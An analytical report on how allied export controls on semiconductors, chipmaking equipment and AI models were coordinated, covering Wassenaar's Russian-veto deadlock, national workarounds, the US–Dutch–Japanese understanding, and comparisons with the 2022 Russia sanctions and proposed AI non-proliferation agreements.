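The Arrangement keeps its deliberations confidential, so no official record shows who blocked what. In its 2024 white paper, the European Commission relied on outside experts and wrote only that Russia was reported to be obstructing new controls. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that researches arms and arms control, were more definite in June 2026. They wrote that Russia had been vetoing new items and that several major proposals had failed since 2022, naming quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as the subjects. NTI also records that the members failed to reach consensus on quantum computing.

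CSIS thinks Russia values its seat for the status and for the chance to veto anything that could harm its economic or security interests. Russia has little reason to help, because many of the other members have restricted exports to it since the invasion and it gains nothing from letting them agree on more restrictions.

It has not blocked everything. In the table, the changes up to 2024 come from NTI's chronology, and the 2025 changes come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

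| Plenary | Some of the changes that passed |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion |
| November 2023 | Controls on high-performance electronic equipment; clearer entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption |
| December 2024 | Updated controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance |
| December 2025 | Updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites; removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |

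SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from its 2026 yearbook, calls such changes incremental. Most of them are, though supersonic flight and submarine propulsion have obvious military uses. The veto therefore seems selective. The chair's statement for 2025 does not mention chipmaking equipment or quantum computers, the subjects on which the members most needed a common rule.

The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026 under a South Korean chair. Members were also to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary there. The press had reported no outcome by the morning of 8 December.

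#### Why the others cannot expel Russia

The Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. The other members could propose one, but all 42 states, including Russia, would have to agree to adopt it. CSIS found few precedents in other international bodies. One is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning either the Arrangement without Russia or cooperation among the other members outside the Arrangement. CSIS warns that trying to push Russia out could alienate other members and end in a "minus several", with the Arrangement losing more than Russia. The participation of India and Turkey is one of the Arrangement's advantages over a group of close American allies.

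### The same controls, country by country

Because each member sets its own export rules, governments could adopt the blocked controls in their own laws. Spain introduced a national list in May 2023, and many others followed in 2024. Most of the dates below come from CSIS, which mixes announcement dates with effective dates.

| Date | Country | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, additive manufacturing |
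| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology, additive manufacturing |
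| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, electron microscopes |

Australia, Finland and Norway also changed their rules that year. The governments said they were making up for the deadlock. Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Norway said that a control works only if as many countries as possible introduce the same one.

The lists are similar but not identical, and the law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *EU updates dual-use control list* that they can differ in language, legal form and coverage. A company that sells from several countries therefore has to check each list. A Wassenaar entry would have given all the countries a common text to copy.

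#### The American licence exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the American rule of 6 September 2024, connected these national lists. It requires a licence to export the items in 24 list entries to almost any country, but its new Implemented Export Controls licence exception removes that requirement for countries with an equivalent control on the same item. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes this as a framework for controls that the United States and its allies have adopted outside any multilateral regime.

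Suppose an American company wants to export a listed cooling system for quantum computers. If the buyer's country controls the same system and the Bureau has recognised that control, the company can ship without applying for a licence. If the buyer is in another Wassenaar country that has not adopted the control, the company normally has to apply, but the Bureau presumes approval. If the buyer is in China, the Bureau presumes denial.

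An ally that adopts the control therefore saves its companies paperwork and waiting time, but it would probably have got the goods anyway. This incentive is much weaker than the American licensing of the 1980s, under which ASML could lose sales if the Dutch government did nothing. The weaker incentive was enough here because the other governments already wanted the controls.

CSIS counted eleven countries that initially qualified for at least some items, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The Bureau lists eligible countries on its website and promised to add others as they adopted the controls. Most of the rule applied from publication, but exporters of quantum items to friendly countries had until 5 November to comply. American law requires the government to keep seeking multilateral controls on these technologies, so the rule did not end its efforts at Wassenaar.

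The 24 entries include etching tools and electron microscopes, but not immersion lithography machines. The United States left those machines to the separate rules aimed at China, which it and the Dutch government had never fully agreed on.

#### The EU update of 8 September 2025

Because member states kept separate national lists, the European Union still had the resale loophole between them, and the Commission had no general power to replace those lists with a common one. On 30 May 2024, foreign ministers asked for more work on a law that would let the EU adopt controls that Russia had blocked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*.

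The Commission eventually used its existing power under the dual-use regulation to update the EU's list to match commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the international regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites this in its recitals as the basis for the new entries. The EU thus relied on consensus among its own 27 members instead of a consensus of 42 states, which Russia could block.

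The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the *Financial Times*, this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The blocked items are numbered in a new "500" series, so exporters can tell them apart from items the regimes have agreed on.

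The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists the additions, which include quantum computers, advanced chips and metal-printing machines. They also include chipmaking equipment such as atomic-layer deposition tools, equipment for growing crystalline layers, EUV pellicles, etching tools and electron microscopes. The Netherlands had controlled the deposition tools, crystal-growth equipment and pellicles since 2023, and Japan had added the microscopes to its controls in 2024.

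The update also covers immersion lithography. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on the new rules, reproduces an entry with the same limits on feature size and overlay as the 2023 Dutch regulation. A control that began in the three-country understanding became law throughout the EU about 26 months after it took effect in the Netherlands, which also closed the resale loophole for these machines. The 1980i, which has a less accurate overlay, remained under the Dutch national control.

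### How long the detour took

Because the talks are confidential, it is impossible to date the veto of each item exactly. The table therefore measures from both the end of the first plenary after the invasion, on 1 December 2022, and the second plenary, on 30 November 2023.

| Legal step | From the 2022 plenary | From the 2023 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish list, 31 May 2023 | 6 months | Already in place |
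| French list, 2 February 2024 | 14 months | 2 months |
| American rule, 6 September 2024 | 21 months | 9 months |
| EU update in force, 15 November 2025 | 35 months | 23 months |

Items that the members agree on at a December plenary normally reach EU law a little over eleven months later. Items blocked in 2022 or 2023 therefore took between one and two years longer. The US delay depends more on the starting date. It was nine months from the 2023 plenary, the same as for the chip-design software, but 21 months from the 2022 plenary, about twice as long.

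The Commission's formal work was a small part of the European delay. The control took effect less than six months after the member states' notice of 23 May 2025. That notice came a year after the ministers' request of May 2024. The governments have not published what they did in that year, but they had to find a legal basis that all 27 member states could accept and agree on which items it would cover.

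Some of the national governments could have moved sooner. Other EU states could have used the same legal power that Spain used in May 2023, provided their own law allowed it. Many probably waited to see whether the next plenary would agree on a common list. The consensus rule can therefore delay national controls too, because a government that expects a common list within a year has less reason to write its own.

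### Would a new body be faster?

CSIS considers a new regime without Russia and finds practical obstacles. Many countries' export laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, so dissolving the Arrangement could undermine those laws. European governments also fear that a new body would openly target China. Replacing CoCom took almost three years despite unusual goodwill between Russia and the West at the time, and a successor to Wassenaar would start in much worse conditions.

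Smaller proposals would leave the Arrangement in place. Some experts favour a G7-style group that would also include other important technology producers, such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Others told CSIS that the American licence exception already works in practice as a multilateral regime. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime, and the 2025 update partly does this. In April 2024 METI said the export control system was "at a turning point" and raised the possibility of working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

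METI's idea addresses a weakness of coordinating outside Wassenaar. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have similar controls, so when an item goes onto the Wassenaar list, controls on it tend to spread well beyond the 42 members. When a dozen countries add an item to their national lists instead, someone has to persuade each further government separately. This approach also depends on the United States and its partners knowing who makes the technology, and CSIS warns that they could leave out an important supplier if their information is out of date.

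#### The question of Chinese membership

Accounts differ on whether China has ever asked to join. Bromley and Maletta write that it applied in the 2000s and that the application is still pending. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 South China Morning Post article published in The Star, quotes a diplomatic source in Vienna as saying that China has "never actually applied". China held five rounds of talks with the Arrangement, the last in 2008. It also applied formally to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, without success, and reports of a Wassenaar application may confuse it with that one. The chair's statement of December 2025 says that members reviewed "current membership applications" but does not name the applicants.

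Admission would need consensus, so either the United States or Japan could block it. Some members took a friendlier view of China in the past. In April 2000 William Reinsch, then the American official in charge of export controls, told senators that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar saw China as "an important market, not a threat". Reinsch co-wrote the CSIS analysis of "Wassenaar minus one" 24 years later.

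Bromley and Maletta suggest that reviewing China's application could encourage it to give up national controls that go beyond the agreed lists, such as those on critical minerals. That might help with minerals, but admitting China would make the Arrangement useless for chipmaking equipment, because China could veto any new control on the machines it wants to buy. China also already follows parts of the Wassenaar lists in its own rules, including some of its drone controls, so the other members would gain less from its membership than they might expect.

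### Slow decisions and useful talks

There is a strong case that the Arrangement is too slow. CSIS points out that it needs unanimity among 42 states and holds only one plenary a year. Bromley and Maletta, who defend the Arrangement, concede that negotiations over new items are often lengthy even without a Russian veto.

They reply that the failed proposals were still useful, because the Arrangement gave governments a place to discuss the controls that they later adopted on their own. There is good evidence for this. The Commission wrote in 2024 that some national lists built on discussions in the regimes. In May of that year the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke of controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". If that was accurate, the experts had largely finished the texts and only Russia's consent was missing. Having those texts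 would also explain how so many governments published similar technical lists within a few months of one another.

The reply works best for quantum computers and additive manufacturing. For chipmaking equipment, some of the text seems to have passed from the three countries to Wassenaar instead. The Dutch list of 2023 followed talks with Washington and Tokyo, and the Dutch government was already writing it when it promised to submit proposals to Wassenaar as well. The three governments had settled the outline of these controls before the other Wassenaar members could consider them.

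Like-minded governments could also have drafted the quantum controls outside the Wassenaar Experts Group, without Russian officials present to learn which thresholds the others considered sensitive. But they would have needed a new forum with its own staff, while the Experts Group already had specialists from nearly all the countries concerned and a shared set of technical definitions.

This drafting work depends on governments continuing to send experts. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contacts with foreign governments. When Russia vetoes a proposal at the plenary, the experts have already drafted it, and other governments can still adopt it. If American specialists stay away, there may be fewer proposals to adopt.

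## How long each route took, and whether the result carries over to other AI inputs

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached agreement much faster than Wassenaar Arrangement members usually do, but were not much faster at turning an agreement into law. The table gives the main intervals in days, which are approximate where public sources give only the month.

| Step | From | To | Days |
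|---|---|---|---|
| Three-country understanding | US rule, 7 October 2022 | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| Dutch letter to parliament | US rule, 7 October 2022 | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| Japanese controls in force | US rule, 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch controls in force | US rule, 7 October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| End of ASML's shipments of its best immersion machines to China | US rule, 7 October 2022 | 1 January 2024 | 451 |
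| Dutch control on the NXT:1980i | US rule, 17 October 2023 | 7 September 2024 | 326 |
| US control on electron microscopes | Japanese announcement, April 2024 | 6 September 2024 | about 145 |
| Dutch control on more inspection equipment | US rule, 2 December 2024 | 1 April 2025 | 120 |
| Further Japanese controls | US rule, 2 December 2024 | late May 2025 | about 175 |
| Allied controls on servicing like the American one | US rule, 7 October 2022 | none by 8 December 2026 | over 1,500 |
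| Wassenaar changes of 2014 in US law | Plenary, December 2014 | 21 May 2015 | under 180 |
| Wassenaar control on chip-design software in US law | Plenary, December 2021 | 14 October 2022 | about 300 |
| Wassenaar changes of 2024 in EU law | Plenary, December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | about 345 |
| Items blocked at Wassenaar, in EU law | Plenary, 1 December 2022 | 15 November 2025 | 1,080 |
| Wassenaar control on intrusion software in US law | Plenary, December 2013 | March 2022 | about 3,000 |

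After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took 217. Both were quicker than the EU's usual 345 days, but the United States put the Wassenaar decisions of 2014 into law in about the same time as Japan took for its 2023 controls. A small group still has to draft thresholds, consult companies and give notice. The notice alone took 61 days in Japan and 63 in the Netherlands.

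The three governments saved most of their time by reaching agreement faster. They agreed 112 days after the American rule, while a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years and Russia can block it. For chipmaking equipment, avoiding Russia's veto mattered far more than drafting quickly, because Wassenaar would probably have produced no agreement to put into law.

The completed rows make the allies look more responsive than they were, because a control that no ally adopted has no interval to measure. Averaging only those rows would give an interval of a year or less, but the allies have still not matched the American control on servicing after more than four years.

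### Starting the clock earlier

The earliest dated American request came during Don Graves's visit to the Netherlands around 1 June 2022. The understanding followed about eight months later, the Japanese controls almost fourteen months later and the Dutch controls fifteen months later. The Dutch controls came about two and a half years after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made its recommendation in early 2021.

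The Wassenaar figures need the same correction, because they count only from the plenary's decision. If experts had already spent a year on each proposal, the chip-design software took almost two years to reach American law, and the blocked items took about four years to reach European law. The three-country route is still faster, but only by months when the Wassenaar item is uncontested.

October 2022 is the right starting date for studying how allies respond once the United States has acted and accepted losses of its own. A government planning a new control should count from the earlier date and expect more than a year to pass between its first request and the last ally's law.

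### Would 150 days be enough?

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days from enactment to match American equipment controls. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan came close to meeting that timeline in the first round. The Dutch minister only announced plans for controls 152 days after the October 2022 US rule.

The allies look faster when measured from the January understanding, when they had already agreed in principle. Japan adopted its final text 116 days later, and the Netherlands published its text after 154. Excluding the notice periods, Japan would have met a 150-day deadline and the Netherlands would have missed it by four days. In the second round, the Dutch took only 120 days to control more inspection equipment, but the list was short and officials probably had a head start.

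The bill would require more than either ally delivered in those cases, including controls on servicing and a policy of denial. American officials could also take up to 60 of the 150 days to list the equipment, which would leave allies as few as 90 days to adopt controls on anything the statute does not already name. The single waiver would extend the deadline to 240 days. Both first-round rules would have met that deadline if the days were counted from the understanding, but neither would have if they were counted from the October rule.

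On the other hand, the allies have known the bill's text since 2 April 2026. If it became law on 31 December, they would have had 273 days' warning before the 150 days began, which a willing government could use to draft its rule. The record suggests that 150 days is about enough to write a narrow rule, but not that it is enough to persuade a government that opposes the policy, as the Dutch government does.

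### The coalition on Russia

A much larger group of countries had acted much faster against Russia eight months before the October 2022 chip rule. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States restricted exports to Russia across seven categories of its control list, from electronics to aerospace, under a policy of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) also extended US licensing to foreign goods made with US technology, but exempted 32 countries from that extension: the 27 members of the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

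The Commerce Department (2022) then exempted South Korea, starting on 4 March (day 8). On day 43 it added four more countries, according to its *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland*. Taiwan received its exemption only in February 2023, a year after the invasion, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Imposes New Expansive Export Controls* (2023).

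On day zero, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted some countries that had promised similar controls but not yet enacted them. The New York Times' *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia* (2022), published on day 20, reports that the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had imposed restrictions by then. The fair comparison is therefore between about 20 days for this coalition and, for chipmaking equipment, 289 days for Japan and 329 for the Netherlands.

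#### Months of preparation

Much of the work came before the period being timed. In September 2021 the United States and the EU set up a working group on export controls under their new Trade and Technology Council. By November, American officials were sharing intelligence with allies and discussing sanctions and export controls, according to an NPR report carried by Prairie Public (2022). Wadhams (2022), in *Many of Biden's own aides*, puts the American preparation at hundreds of hours over five months. A month before the invasion, officials described weeks of planning with European allies in case Russia cut energy supplies (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2022).

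The detailed talks on export controls took about four weeks. Commerce Department officials held more than 50 discussions with other governments between late January and 24 February. Matthew Borman, who had three decades of experience in the department, spoke to the European Commission and other governments almost daily, then flew to Brussels in mid-February with an aerospace engineer to go through spreadsheets of technical descriptions. The Commission had to consult all 27 member states. The Europeans wanted Russia to keep access to parts for nuclear reactor safety, and at least one country wanted to keep selling cars to Russia.

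The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* (2022) credits the working group for the speed of the response, because the experts on both sides already knew each other. Even counting from September 2021, the effort took about six months to produce controls in most of the countries. Counting from Graves's visit, the chip controls took more than twice as long.

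#### The invasion

Some European governments were reluctant because the controls would cost their companies several billion dollars a year. When talks stalled, American negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022) quotes her telling her counterparts that once people were dying, "you're not going to want to be a holdout". All of them agreed before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Raimondo later said that they agreed, and did so quickly, because of the threat of an imminent attack.

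The freeze on the Russian central bank's foreign assets helps to separate the effect of the war from the effect of preparation. American officials did not propose it to allies before the invasion, because they feared that Russia would hear of it and move the money. They raised it afterward, and the Europeans agreed almost immediately. The war alone was therefore enough to secure agreement on a measure that a government can describe in a sentence, but a list of controlled technologies had to be written before governments could adopt it.

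The secrecy also prevented the kind of advance warning that weakened the chip controls, which Chinese buyers knew about months ahead. The coalition could not hide its export controls as completely, but it did not publish the thresholds and then wait two months.

#### The exemption

The New York Times reported that the breakthrough in the February talks came when the Americans offered not to apply their rule on foreign-made goods in countries that adopted their own controls. Borman said this "was really the key piece", because allies had long objected to the reach of American export law.

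Officials had already heard that objection. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said that in autumn 2021 the working group asked companies what they wanted from transatlantic cooperation (Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). It heard that American jurisdiction over European products discouraged European firms from working with American ones, and officials wrote the exemption with those comments in mind.

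It also put pressure on countries outside it. In early March, South Korean exporters feared that the American rule would affect them because they rely on US technology. The Nation Thailand's *S. Korea says mobile phones, other consumer goods* (2022) reports that on 3 March the trade ministry in Seoul was reassuring them about phones and cars. The exemption came the next day.

#### Fast but leaky

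The coalition went further than the three governments did on chips. Its members accepted a common policy of denying export licences, whereas each had previously made its own licensing decisions. They also adopted controls on items that only the United States had restricted before.

The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, found that Russia still imported $8.77 billion of high-priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Many of these were common electronic parts, which distributors in countries without controls could resell. A lithography machine the size of a bus is much harder to divert. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore had controls that worked well on the machines they covered, even though they coordinated more slowly than the coalition that sanctioned Russia.

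### What made some steps quick

The number of governments explains little of the difference in speed. Thirty-three governments agreed on controls on Russia faster than three agreed on controls on chipmaking equipment. Unanimous decisions can also be quick. EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and all 27 gave it within weeks. Wassenaar is stuck because one government with a veto wants the controls to fail. A small group has an advantage mainly because it can choose its members and leave out such a government.

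The concentration of supply matters more for whether an agreement among a few states is enough than for how quickly they reach it. The three countries alone could cut off nearly all advanced lithography. By contrast, Kendler's figures show that the United States supplied only about 5 percent of Russia's imports, and the whole coalition about half. Concentration may even have slowed the chip talks, because it gave the Dutch government a single very valuable company to protect and the leverage to do so.

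A government needs executive authority to act quickly, but having it does not make the government decide sooner. Kevin Wolf, the former American official who predicted the gaps in the allied chip rules, told the British parliament that export control agencies must be able to act without waiting for new legislation (Wolf (2022), in *Written evidence submitted by Kevin J. Wolf*). He thought that only the American agency could then do so. Within months, Dutch and Japanese ministers showed that they could at least add machines to a list under existing powers. They had held those powers throughout 2022 but declined to use them. A lack of authority may still have prevented quick decisions on named companies.

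Earlier talks had a similar role. In March 2022 Kendler said that she or Borman spoke to a foreign counterpart every day and that the allies were closer on export controls than they had been in decades. Seven months later the same American administration, with the same working relationships, could not get a Dutch or Japanese commitment before issuing its chip rule. Good contacts let officials finish the Russian controls in four weeks once their ministers wanted those controls.

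The evidence on American leverage is mixed. The exemption seems to have worked quickly in the case of Russia. But the Dutch government had a similar offer on the 1980i from October 2023 and took 326 days to accept it. The United States also openly threatened the Dutch government in summer 2024, with no immediate result. The first chip understanding came when the United States had no rule covering Dutch or Japanese machines. Leverage probably affects which form of control an ally prefers, and who issues the licences, more than when the ally adopts controls.

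The Russian case differs mainly because the allies saw the danger in the same way and at the same time, and accepted the financial losses they expected. China's progress in chips gave them no such shared moment, and the Dutch and Japanese companies had far more to lose. This is the most plausible explanation for the difference in speed, though two cases cannot prove it.

### How far the record can be trusted

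The chip controls may be more an example of one government pressing two others than of coordination. The United States wrote the first rule, sent the delegations and set the agenda. SWP, a German think tank, contrasts the Russia coalition with the October 2022 measures, which the United States adopted without its allies' explicit consent. If the Netherlands and Japan agreed because of US pressure, the 112 days are weak evidence of what a group of equals could achieve.

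There is a good deal of truth in this, but the allies still had a real say in the result, even though the relationship was unequal. Under pressure alone, the Netherlands and Japan would presumably have copied more of the American controls. They chose their own thresholds, rejected a presumption of denial and never restricted servicing in general. Japan moved first on electron microscopes, and the United States followed about five months later. Wolf notes that in the Russian case, European authorities led on some items that the United States had not previously controlled.

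The sample is also tiny. The rows for chipmaking equipment involve the same three governments, much the same officials and one target, so each later step depends on the earlier ones, and the rows amount to one case observed several times. A change in any single fact, such as ASML's nationality or the date of an American election, might have changed all the intervals. The numbers show that such steps can happen in 112 or 329 days, but they are a poor basis for predicting an average.

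Another limit is that China had no seat in the talks and did not have to accept anything. Weinstein (2022), in *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, warned five months into the war that the success against Russia was unique and that the same approach to China would yield "vastly different results". She was speaking about how well the controls would work, but the warning also applies to speed. Suppliers who agree to withhold a product need only trust one another. An agreement in which rivals limit their own AI development would need the consent of the state that most wants to avoid the limits, and some way to check that it complies. Wassenaar since 2022 is the closest example in this record of a negotiation that includes the target.

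### AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

The United States did not need an ally's consent to restrict AI chips. American companies design most of the leading ones. Taiwan manufactures most of them, but the October 2022 rule covered certain foreign-made advanced chips from the start, so the United States did not have to wait for Taiwan to change its laws.

The United States acted alone, but its control was still slow to work. Nvidia, the leading American designer, sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that stayed below the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said that these chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced tighter thresholds on 17 October 2023, 375 days after the original control. CSIS reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of those chips, the H800. The poorly chosen threshold thus caused a longer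 delay than the wait for the Dutch controls.

High-bandwidth memory went uncontrolled for longer. The United States restricted it on 2 December 2024, 787 days after the first chip rule. South Korean companies make much of the world's supply, and the rule covers their sales from South Korea, which is not exempt.

The table summarises what CSIS found about the legal powers of three governments whose help would matter for chips, memory and the parts of chipmaking machines.

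| | Items outside the international lists | Named foreign buyers | Services by its own citizens and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Can control them; has a partial China-wide control on advanced chips | Can restrict them, but less broadly than the US | Export law covers only weapons of mass destruction; other rules restrict help to China's chip industry |
| South Korea | Can control them | Can restrict them, but less broadly than the US | Export law covers only weapons of mass destruction; a law protecting industrial technology can stop transfers to China |
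| Germany | Can control them under Article 9 of the EU regulation | No such power; needs sanctions | Only weapons of mass destruction |

All three could therefore put AI chips or chipmaking equipment on a national list without waiting for Wassenaar. The EU's own update has covered advanced chips in Germany too since November 2025. Judging by Japan and the Netherlands, a willing government would need six or seven months after a political decision to bring a rule into force.

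South Korea and Taiwan also have legal powers that were missing in the Dutch and Japanese cases. According to an industry report quoted by CSIS, South Korea has used its technology-protection law "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to China that would harm Korean competitiveness. Taiwan restricts its citizens and firms from supporting China's chip industry. These laws serve commercial aims as much as security, but they could help close the gap in servicing and technical advice that has stayed open since 2022.

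It is unclear whether either government wants to go further. South Korean chipmakers own large plants in China, which gives Seoul a strong reason to be cautious. As long as American rules cover the memory, a matching Korean control would add local enforcement but expose South Korea more directly to Chinese retaliation. The three-country precedent applies best to goods that the United States cannot control as easily by itself, or would rather not control over an ally's objections.

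### AI models

Controls on AI models were introduced and withdrawn much faster than controls on machines, and without any allied agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) under export control for the first time. The threshold was $10^{26}$ computing operations in training. The framework also gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips, capped sales to most other countries and nearly banned sales to countries under a US arms embargo.

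The framework sorted America's allies into ranked groups without asking them to adopt any controls of their own. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that allies in the middle group objected strongly. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, after about four months and before its main obligations took effect.

The next attempt was a letter to one company. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable or its more specialised Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence users in China,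 Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the episode began (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

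This control took effect faster than any other in this record because hardly anyone had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other government departments had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said that the department had never used this power, which comes from the export control law of 2018. The legal basis is still uncertain because, as the Harvard Law Review points out, nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

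The effect of a delay also differs between models and machines. A foreign user cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on its provider's computers, because the provider can cut off that access within hours. A buyer who already has a lithography machine still needs parts and engineers to keep using it. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs neither, so a control that arrives after the weights are published is almost useless.

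The supply of models is also less concentrated among allies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was well behind those models, but still good enough to be of some use to a customer the United States had cut off. If the targeted state is itself a leading producer, its rivals cannot agree to withhold the product the way the Netherlands could withhold EUV machines.

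Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to encryption in the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict a technology that researchers could publish and programmers could copy. The United States had largely given up by 2000. They also expect sudden withdrawals to push allies towards building their own systems, as Europe built Galileo because it could not fully rely on American satellite navigation. A control that one state imposes within days may therefore make later coordination harder.

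### A precedent for wider agreements

Some writers on AI governance see the chip controls as a first step towards broader international control of AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would have to regulate advanced AI, overseen by an international agency, and those that refused could not import the best chips. Belfield thinks this could work partly because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

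Events since 2022 support part of this. A few governments can begin withholding an essential input within months and keep doing so for years. The evidence for using access as a reward is weaker. The existing controls include no conditions China could meet to regain access to the machines, so nobody has tested whether a state would accept oversight in return for chips. Belfield also expects the work to be slow, and notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

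Building the hardware to verify a treaty may take longer than negotiating one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites Belfield's description of the chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, then asks which technologies a treaty would need to check compliance. One is a meter built into each chip to count its computations. Developing such features would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Even if governments agreed as fast as the three did in 2023, they would have to wait for the hardware unless companies had started developing it well before the talks.

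Even the shorter intervals are long compared with the pace of AI development. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows by a factor of $2^{112/182.5} \approx 1.5$ in the 112 days the three governments took to reach their understanding, by about 3.5 in the 329 days before the Dutch controls took effect, and by about 60 in the 1,080 days the blocked Wassenaar items took to reach EU law. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, but scores on tests of ability have also risen quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as the best one eighteen months earlier. If AI begins to speed up its own development, even more progress will occur in each interval.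 A threshold based on the largest models when talks begin could be well out of date by the time the last government puts it into force.
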